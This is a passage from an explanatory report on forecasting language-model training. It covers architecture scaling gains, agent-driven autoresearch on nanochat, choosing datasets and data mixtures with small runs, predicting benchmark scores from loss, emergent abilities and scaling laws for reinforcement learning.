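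The estimate relies on a very long extrapolation. By the 20-token rule, a model trained with 1.3×10^22 operations would have about 10 billion weights, roughly 360 times as many as the largest model in the experiments. The calculation assumes that both kinds of network continue along the same curves over that whole distance, with the same floor, and that developers followed the 2020 rule and then the Chinchilla rule. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, the changes in network and rule still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are less certain.

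The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline, as Wen and colleagues found with AdamW. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. The study's total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Better data might account for part of the difference, but they ran no experiments on datasets. According to an outside critique they cite, the 22,000 could also be too high, perhaps by a factor of ten.

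The finding that most other changes give a constant gain is also limited, because it comes from models with at most 29 million weights. Those models could not have shown the decline in Muon's lead between 130 million and 1.2 billion weights, or the surge in hyper-connections at 27 billion. A measure based only on compute also understates the value of a method like QK-norm, which prevents failures that small models don't have at ordinary learning rates.

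The results fit fairly well with Cagnetta and colleagues' conjecture that a broad class of networks shares one exponent. The old and new transformers behaved like members of such a class, but the LSTM did not. The comparison is loose because the conjecture applies when only data limits the model, and Gundlach and colleagues varied data and model size together. If someone could work out beforehand which networks belong to the class, developers would know which gains in small models to expect at full size, without having to measure the curves as they do now.

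The study also makes forecasting harder, because the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformers and only increase the training compute. Compared with LSTMs, their methods would seem to become 63% more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain would stay at a factor of two. Someone who extended the first trend could predict rapid progress in methods even though the methods hadn't changed.

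### Letting AI agents run the experiments

If nobody can predict which gains will last at larger scale, a developer might do better to try an enormous number of changes and test the ones that help on larger and larger models. AI agents have made this much easier. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, presented *autoresearch*, a system in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better.

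*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of under 3%. An earlier run kept 29 of 276 changes, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* on the blog Garry's List.

The 20 changes the agent made to a 12-layer model also worked in one with 24 layers. Karpathy maintains nanochat, a project for training small chat models cheaply, and records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, from 2019. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that the changes "easily translated" to the larger model and cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round of automated search cut it to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of software projects.

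| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours to match GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Starting point | 3.04 |
| February 2 | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 |
| February 5 | Batches twice as large | 2.76 |
| March 4 | A different dataset | 2.02 |
| March 9 | Changes found by the agent | 1.80 |
| March 14 | Second round of automated search | 1.65 |

This is a strong argument for trial and error. The agent found the 20 changes in two days, and nobody had to explain why any of them worked. The test at 24 layers was also fairly careful, with five identical runs that scored well above the target on average.

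Such care was necessary because a single run can easily make a useless change look good. When Karpathy trained the previous recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs missed the target of 0.2565. The loss is steadier than the score, but a search through hundreds of changes will still keep a few useless ones by luck. The test at 24 layers measured all the agent's changes together, so it doesn't show how many of them still helped.

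Some settings did not carry over. Karpathy had chosen a batch of about 500,000 tokens for the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model trained better with a million. An agent that experimented only on the small model would have had no reason to change the batch size. Karpathy then wrote a rule that calculates it from the depth, and nanochat now accepts only changes that work at every depth. That requirement excludes many gains that exist only in small models, even when nobody knows their cause.

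Improvements also become harder to find once the easy ones have been made. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested a team of agents on the same five-minute task. From the original starting point, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that took a single agent 65. Both then started from an already improved recipe and a list of ideas that had failed. This time the team kept 7 of the 93 changes it tried, and the single agent kept none of 100.

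Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch mostly rediscovered AutoML, older software that searches automatically for good settings and designs. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't read research, write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), which compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, gives both sides some support. When the methods could only adjust a fixed list of settings, classical search beat the agents, even those using leading models from early 2026. An agent that could rewrite the code did about as well as classical search but took roughly four times as long to get there.

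A more serious limit may be the kind of change that agents find. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined and adapted known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most past progress came from a structural change of that kind. More capable agents may well find such changes, but a search that keeps only what helps within five minutes could discard them.

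Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to use this approach, with many agents tuning small models while developers "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A nanochat run takes about 4×10^19 operations, and Chinchilla took more than 10,000 times as many. The plan works if problems appear while the model is still small enough for the developer to go back. With hyper-connections, the loss surged at 27 billion weights, and DeepSeek found the cause before training a model about 60 times larger. But when Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a problem appeared only in the main run.

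## Choosing training data with small experiments

The largest improvement in nanochat's record came mainly from switching to a different dataset. Developers of large models also have to choose which sources of text to use, how strictly to filter out poor pages and how many near-duplicates to remove. They usually train the same small model on each candidate dataset, rank the results, and use the best one for the large run. They don't need to know why one dataset is better, but the ranking has to stay the same as models grow.

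### How often small runs find the better dataset

To check whether the ranking holds, someone has to train large models on the losing datasets too, which developers rarely do. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 datasets in *DataDecide*. Some were well-known collections of web text, and others were variants made by removing code, filtering more strictly for quality, or mixing two collections in different proportions. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds per size. This took about 820,000 GPU hours, roughly three times as many as SmolLM3's main run.

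They then compared the datasets in pairs. The winner of each pair was the dataset whose billion-weight models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. A developer who had ranked the datasets using models with 150 million weights would have picked the winner in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices would have been wrong.

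Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models per dataset, and none gave better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. Fitted curves should have had an advantage, because they can show one dataset overtaking another as models grow. The datasets' curves did seem to cross often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

An 80% success rate on pairs is less reassuring for a developer with several candidates. Suppose one of five datasets is the best, the other four are equally good, and small runs correctly rank the best above any given one of the others 80% of the time. If the errors in the small runs follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best dataset will score higher than all four others about 56% of the time.

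Small runs are less reliable for close candidates, because the 80% figure is an average that includes pairs in which one dataset is clearly worse. If each comparison is right only 60% of the time, the best of the five ranks first in about 29% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. A wrong choice between nearly equal datasets makes little difference, but a developer who makes many such choices could lose much of the possible gain. A safer approach is to use the small runs to discard the worst candidates and then test the best few at a larger size.

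Some pairs of datasets may be too close to rank reliably at any affordable model size. The scores of billion-weight models trained on the same dataset had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a real advantage of one point would be easy to miss.

### When the learning rate changes the ranking

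At each model size, *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset, as most such comparisons do. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this only looks fair, because developers tune the settings of a large run to suit its data and so need to know which dataset will be best after tuning.

Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, with a version that had more of the repeated text removed. They trained models with 125 million weights on each dataset, using two similar, reasonable learning rates. DCLM gave a lower loss and better test scores at the lower rate, but the other version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

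Their explanation starts from a single step of gradient descent. The step changes the loss on the test text by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the gradient from the training data lines up with the gradient of the test loss, and b depends on the curvature of the test loss along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 2 and b = 200, and dataset B has a = 1.8 and b = 100. With a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.0019 and B by 0.00175, so A looks better. With a rate of 0.006, A lowers it by 0.0084 and B by 0.0090, and the ranking flips.

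At a very low learning rate the curvature term almost disappears, so the ranking depends only on a. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models at a rate of 0.00001 or less, which is 10 to 100 times below the usual level. The rate must be far below one divided by the largest curvature of the test loss, a quantity closely related to the sharpness involved in the edge of stability. Models trained this slowly perform poorly, but the developer only needs to rank them.

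They tested the proposal on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one, which took more than 20,000 training runs in all. They compared the small and large models' rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models at rates below 0.0001. Developers who used ordinary rates and tested only the top few datasets at full size could get a loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary.

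The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but not why a tiny learning rate should identify the best dataset after tuning. In the example above, a tiny rate favors A, but when each dataset gets its own best rate, B lowers the loss by 0.0162 and A by 0.0100. To support this part of their argument, Wang and colleagues rely on experiments and a theorem about random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough, training it at a tiny rate ranks two datasets the same way as an infinitely wide network would. Language models learn in every layer, so the theorem makes the result more plausible for them but doesn't prove it.

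Training dynamics suggested a fix that takes little compute, and experiments showed that it worked for models with up to a billion weights that saw each text only once. Another limitation is that, at a tiny learning rate, the loss mostly measures how similar the training text is to the test text, so a developer who chooses unsuitable test text will get a stable ranking of training datasets by their similarity to the wrong text.

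### Predicting the best mixture of sources

Most training sets combine several sources, such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. There are far too many possible proportions to try them all, so researchers fit *data-mixing laws*, formulas that predict the loss from the share of each source. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, add one term to the usual scaling law:

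L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here h₁ is the share of the first source, C₁ reflects how useful that source is for the text they measure the loss on, and γ₁ determines how quickly adding more of it stops helping. They fit all the constants to small runs, separately for each kind of text they measure the loss on.

Suppose a developer mixes web pages and code and measures the loss on code. Web pages have C = 2 and γ = 1, and code has C = 20 and γ = 0.5. If code makes up 4% of the mixture, the new term is 0.169. At 16% it falls to 0.103, and at 36% to 0.075. The first increase lowers the term more than twice as much as the second, even though it adds less code. The loss on web pages will probably rise as the share of code grows, and the developer can use the fitted formulas to find the best compromise.

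Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained on seven sources. They then used it to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion weights, trained on new proportions of those sources. The average error ranged from 0.31% on one collection of web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia. They also used the law to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-weight model, to get a low loss on a small, high-quality dataset. The model scored 37% on MMLU, while one trained on the sources' original proportions scored 25%, no better than guessing.

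The small runs behind these forecasts together took about four times as much compute as training one of the 7-billion-weight models, although further tests suggested that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough to fit the law.

### Why the best mixture can change with size

In the formula above, the term for the mixture contains neither N nor D, which implies that the best proportions are the same for every model. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found evidence against this. They trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. On mathematics, the large model's improvement over the small one was 2.4 times the medium model's, but on knowledge it was 4.3 times. If growth gave the model proportionally more capacity for both subjects, the two ratios should have been similar. They conclude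 that training divides a model's capacity differently as the model grows.

They built this into a new law and fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion weights, of which 150 million were active for each token. They then used it to choose the data for a model with 55 billion weights, 1.2 billion of them active. The model scored up to 3% higher on benchmarks than it did with data mixtures chosen by earlier methods, and the search took half as much compute.

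*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives a fuller account of how sources compete. It treats each source as a collection of skills, some common and some rare. All sources share the common ones, such as basic grammar, while the rare ones mostly belong to a single source. A model with limited capacity learns the skills that lower its training loss most. Adding code to the mixture means that rare programming skills lower the loss more, so the model learns them in place of rare skills from other sources. This is why the loss on one source depends on the shares of all the others.

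In practice, the best training mixture is often quite different from the target. Competition for capacity alone can't explain this, because it implies that a developer who cared equally about four sources should always train on equal amounts of each. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second effect: a model learns a skill imprecisely if it sees too few examples. This moves the best mixture toward sources that are harder to learn.

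The formula was derived for a simplified linear model and tested on 64 language models with a billion weights each, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. Its average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the best purely empirical law. It also had fewer fitted constants, 85 compared with 595.

In another test, they fitted their formula only to models with 122 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for a model with a billion. The larger model reached the same loss as one trained on a mixture from a law that Shukor and colleagues had fitted to many sizes, including the target size. It also beat a model trained on the small models' best mixture. Knowing the mechanism seems to have been an advantage over curve fitting alone, because the formula correctly predicted how the best mixture would change with size.

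### What happens when the sources change

Mixing laws assume a fixed list of sources, but developers keep changing the list. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights, repeatedly added, removed, split and rewrote datasets. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m sources, or 195 runs for the 64 sources in their largest experiment. Instead of repeating every run after each change, they kept the old proportions among the unaffected sources and recalculated the rest. Over five changes, this took 74% fewer runs and kept 95% of the benefit, although a new source always needed new runs.

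These runs can use very small models, but the smallest give less reliable rankings. Rankings from models with 30 million weights had a correlation of about 0.90 with those from models with a billion, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million weights. The fitted laws were also too noisy to follow exactly. Large models did better when Chen and colleagues kept the mixture somewhat closer to the sources' natural proportions than the law recommended.

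Reusing a mixture chosen for a similar collection would save a developer new runs, but the mixture may not suit the new data. *Chameleon* (2025) tested this by training a model with 684 million weights on one collection, using proportions that a mixing law had recommended for another. The model did better on scientific papers and code than one trained with the paper's own method, which needs much less compute, but worse on books and general web text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixing law, since nobody had fitted it to the collection used for training.

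### Learning from finished models

Researchers can also look for patterns in models that other people have already trained. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion weights and recorded their architecture and the makeup of their training data. They trained a program to predict each model's scores on 12 benchmarks, first from its size and amount of training text alone, then with the other features added. The added features reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Features of the data mattered more than most details of the architecture.

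The share of code was one of the most informative features. Models trained on more code did better at programming but worse on several tests of ordinary language. The best compromise was between 15% and 25% code, while about 8% was best for language tasks alone. Liu and colleagues then trained models with 460 million weights on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed with these findings.

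That check matters because developers who use a lot of code may also differ in other ways that affect their models' scores. The check was small, however, with only 10 billion tokens per model. The prediction method also isn't suited to models outside the range of sizes it was trained on, and it can't predict the effect of data that none of the 92 models used.

### The value of a new kind of data

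Developers currently can't determine how useful a new kind of data is before anyone trains on it. A company deciding whether to pay mathematicians to write out their reasoning, for example, has to obtain a sample and train small models on it. The results may still be misleading. If Dai and Zheng are right, a small model uses its limited capacity for common skills, so data that mainly teaches rare skills could look nearly useless until the model is much larger.

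This gap is the best argument that developers need a theory of data, which would let them measure a source's value from the text itself. Dai and Zheng's formula gives some idea of what they would have to measure. It describes each source by five constants, including how quickly its skills become rare, but researchers can currently find those constants only by training models on the source. Cagnetta and colleagues came closer with their derived exponents, but each one describes a single text and still depends on a trained model. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much a new source overlaps with the old ones, or how much it would help with a task unlike either.

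The value of a dataset depends partly on the model and on how the developer trains it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a small change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets, and Li and colleagues found that a larger model helped more in some subjects than in others. A theory of data that considered only the text could not predict either effect.

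## Predicting abilities from loss and from reinforcement learning runs

A developer who has chosen the data and forecast the loss still doesn't know the finished model's *downstream performance*, meaning its results on tasks people want done, such as fixing a program or solving a physics problem. The loss averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill, so predicting a test score from the loss takes a further step.

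### From loss to a test score

To predict a large model's test score, developers usually forecast its loss from small runs, then fit a second curve that relates loss to the score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

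They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text given by the 20-token rule. The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute of the two large runs combined.

For the first step, they measured the loss only on the correct answers to a test's questions. This *task loss* followed the same kind of scaling law as ordinary loss, with different constants for each test. For the second step, they used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which one can write as

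accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it reaches half that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Errors can enter at both steps, and an error in the loss changes the predicted score most where the curve is steepest, so the forecast is least reliable where the model is gaining the ability. For a test with four options, b = 0.25 and a = 0.75. If L₀ = 0.8 and k = 10, a model with a task loss of 0.80 scores 62.5%. If the developer forecasts a loss 5% too high, at 0.84, the predicted score is 55.1%, which is 7 points too low. At a true loss of 1.20, where the model is barely better than guessing, the same 5% error changes the predicted score by less than a point.

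The table gives the results for the model with 7 billion weights.

| Test | Predicted accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | −0.6 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | −0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | +1.2 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | −8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | −10.4 |

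On the first four tests, the predictions for both models were off by no more than about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. This difference was hard to foresee from the small models' results, because both curves fitted them closely on every test.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both steps made the predicted score too low. Even with the true task loss, the second curve would have given a score 7.6% too low, which accounts for about 4.7 of the 10.4 points. On Social IQa, the errors partly canceled because the loss forecast was too pessimistic and the second curve too optimistic, so this prediction, one of the four good ones, was partly luck.

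Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tests from the original collection because the small models did not improve steadily on them. They scored each model by which answer's text it assigned the highest probability, instead of showing it all the options and asking for a letter. Models can't answer in letters until they have several billion weights, so the ladder could not have predicted scores in that format.

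### Forecasts from other people's models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead of training a series of models of increasing size. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarize most of the differences between models. The researchers computed these numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of test scores that vary most from model to model. The first number roughly measures general ability.

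Within a family of models, these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level, but two models at the same level should do about equally well on a new test. Researchers can therefore pool models from many developers and fit a single sigmoid that predicts scores on the new test from general ability. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict how well stronger ones would perform, including how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

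The method takes little compute, but it needs a model's own test scores, which don't exist until the model is trained. To forecast an untrained model's abilities, a developer has to extend the trend of its family, and a model with a new recipe may not belong to any existing family. The method is therefore much better at predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others than at predicting the effect of a new optimizer.

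*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six methods for forecasting agent performance. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict either the first principal component of benchmark scores or a rating based on people's comparisons of models, then use that to predict the score. Forecasting from release date works without knowing a model's compute, but it depends on the whole field continuing to progress at the same pace.

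### How often the trend breaks

Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of loss for models trained on a great deal of text held up well, and they had also reported reliable scaling on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined each of that study's 46 tests separately and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

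These two findings are compatible, because Gadre and colleagues forecast the average over many tests, and irregularities tend to cancel in an average. Such a forecast can give a company a general idea of how good its next model will be, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will acquire a particular skill.

The 39% may be too low for larger models. In a second set of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, the reading test BoolQ showed no trend, but only because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer in the models from Gadre's study, which covered a wider range of losses.

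Other seemingly harmless changes had larger effects. On CommonsenseQA, results for the models in Gadre's study first moved in one direction and then reversed, while results for the second set followed a clean trend. Both groups of researchers trained on some of the same text and used the same test, but with different numbers of answer choices and different model architectures.

The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to get much better scores at any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code and C4 contains very little, and training on code lowers the loss on code without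 improving common sense much. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. If so, the invented team can fit the relation between loss and test scores once and reuse it for its new optimizer, but it would need a new fit after changing its dataset. This result comes from comparing many models, and nobody can yet derive it from the way training works.

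### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted such abilities.

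Rylan Schaeffer and two coauthors replied in 2023 that the way researchers score the answers often creates the jump. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-token answer only if every token is right. If it gets each token right independently with probability p, its score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
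| 98% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each token, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think it had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and coauthors found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Many of the jumps disappeared with smoother scores.

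This helps forecasting, because a developer can extrapolate the smooth quantity and then convert it to a score for whole answers. But users usually need the whole answer to be right, and the conversion magnifies forecasting errors where the curve is steep. In the example, forecasting 92% accuracy per token instead of 90% raises the predicted score from 59% to 66%.

The reply doesn't explain every case. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites later work in which better metrics reduced the irregularity but didn't remove it, and Lourie and colleagues mention breakthroughs that other researchers call "stubbornly emergent".

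Training dynamics provide separate evidence that some skills really form abruptly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records what came before each token. In the transformers they tested, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just when the models became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. The sentence-structure representation that Biderman and colleagues describe also formed suddenly.

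However, these changes were sudden within one training run, while Wei and colleagues described differences between small and large models. A comparison of finished models will show a jump if only the larger ones form induction heads before training ends, but not if models of every size form them early on. To make a forecast from such a mechanism, researchers would have to calculate when the change will happen in a model nobody has trained.

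### Equal loss, unequal ability

All these forecasts were for models that had only been pretrained, and pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. In December 2026 Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

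| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses are comparable only within a company. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but the score rose by 22 points across the three. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Ranking OpenAI's models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first.

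The three Claude models had the same loss to three decimal places, as one would expect if the later ones reused an earlier pretrained model. In that case, the loss could not have reflected the improvement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the new reasoning techniques have roughly a tenfold effect, which suggests how much a forecast based on loss leaves out. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million.

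In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked at open reasoning models in November 2026. Among models whose pretrained versions had equal loss, the capability score rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Someone who tracked only loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading closed models.

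A difference in loss can also overstate a difference in ability. Kaplan says a developer could raise the loss by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. The loss drops sharply during this final stage of pretraining, as Schaipp and colleagues' convex bound correctly predicts. If Kaplan is right, some of that drop may not matter for the finished model, so a theory could predict the loss curve very well and still predict ability poorly.

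### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers could fill this gap if they could forecast reinforcement learning as well as they forecast pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) is the main attempt to do this. The study used over 400,000 GPU hours, more than SmolLM3's main training run.

In most of the experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to solve math problems. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes each right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

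To measure progress, the researchers set aside 1,000 problems and recorded the share of answers to them that were correct, called the *pass rate*. They found that it followed a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after C hours of computing and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. They chose this formula because it fitted more stably than a power law, not because they had derived it.

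The formula separates a recipe's ceiling from the speed at which it gets there, which a short test does not distinguish. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.25 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 4,000 hours to get halfway, and the second has a ceiling of 0.52 but gets halfway in 1,500.

| GPU hours | Higher ceiling, slower | Lower ceiling, faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
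| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

A developer who stopped after 2,000 hours would pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, where small batches did better at first but larger ones overtook them. They hoped to estimate each run's ceiling by fitting the curve to the early part of the run, without having to finish it.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested the forecasts on two long runs. For the model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours and continued the run to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and continued to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curves. Three runs with identical settings gave ceilings that varied by about ±0.02, so smaller differences between recipes could be due to chance.

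These forecasts cover a much shorter range than the best ones for pretraining. Each predicted a run's results at two or three times the compute already spent on it, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The formula also applies to only one model and one set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues leave a law covering different model sizes to future work.

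The method also works only for recipes that stay stable. Some of the choices tested made training break down after about 4,000 hours, and a curve fitted to the stable part of a run would not have predicted this.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested each choice on a basic recipe. A few of them raised the ceiling:

- *Precision.* Calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.
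- *The loss function.* Two newer methods, CISPO and GSPO, ended well above the common method DAPO.
- *Batch size and answer length.* Larger batches and longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed training at first but led to a higher pass rate.
- *Model size.* The mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the compute.

Other choices mostly changed how fast the model improved. Letting the program that writes answers keep working while another program updates the weights reduced idle time, so the model approached about the same ceiling sooner. Three ways of normalizing the rewards gave similar results. Writing more answers to fewer problems, with the total number of answers held constant, made almost no difference.

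The developer MiniMax had earlier identified why precision has this effect. The program that writes the answers and the one that updates the weights use different code, so they round differently and can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training program multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. If that ratio is 0.30 to 0.27 only because of rounding, the contribution is 11% too large. The mismatch is worst in the last layer, where Chen and colleagues found that rounding contributed to late failures in pretraining.

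Whether a choice changed the ceiling or only the speed depended on the rest of the recipe. The researchers started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and ran each version for 16,000 hours. Most of the ceilings barely changed. Going back to DAPO slowed training but gave a similar ceiling. Going back to lower precision made little difference in the model with 8 billion weights but made the larger model worse.

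Khatri and colleagues kept the 32-bit calculation because they knew which numerical problem it prevented and expected that problem to return under other conditions. Someone who had seen only the test on the smaller model could reasonably have dropped it. But even knowing the mechanism, they could not have predicted that the gain would be 0.09 in one recipe and nearly zero in another.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the sigmoid again and found that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, at far more compute than most researchers have. It compared the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the measured part of the runs with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

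The slower of the two invented recipes shows why a good fit isn't enough to tell which law is right. At 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 hours, its pass rate is 0.43, 0.49 and 0.54, close to a steady gain of 0.054 per doubling. The simple law gives 0.59 at 32,000 hours and 0.68 at 100,000, while the sigmoid gives 0.57 and 0.60. A developer with data from only the first 16,000 hours can forecast the next doubling fairly well under either law, but the estimated ceiling comes largely from choosing a formula that has one.

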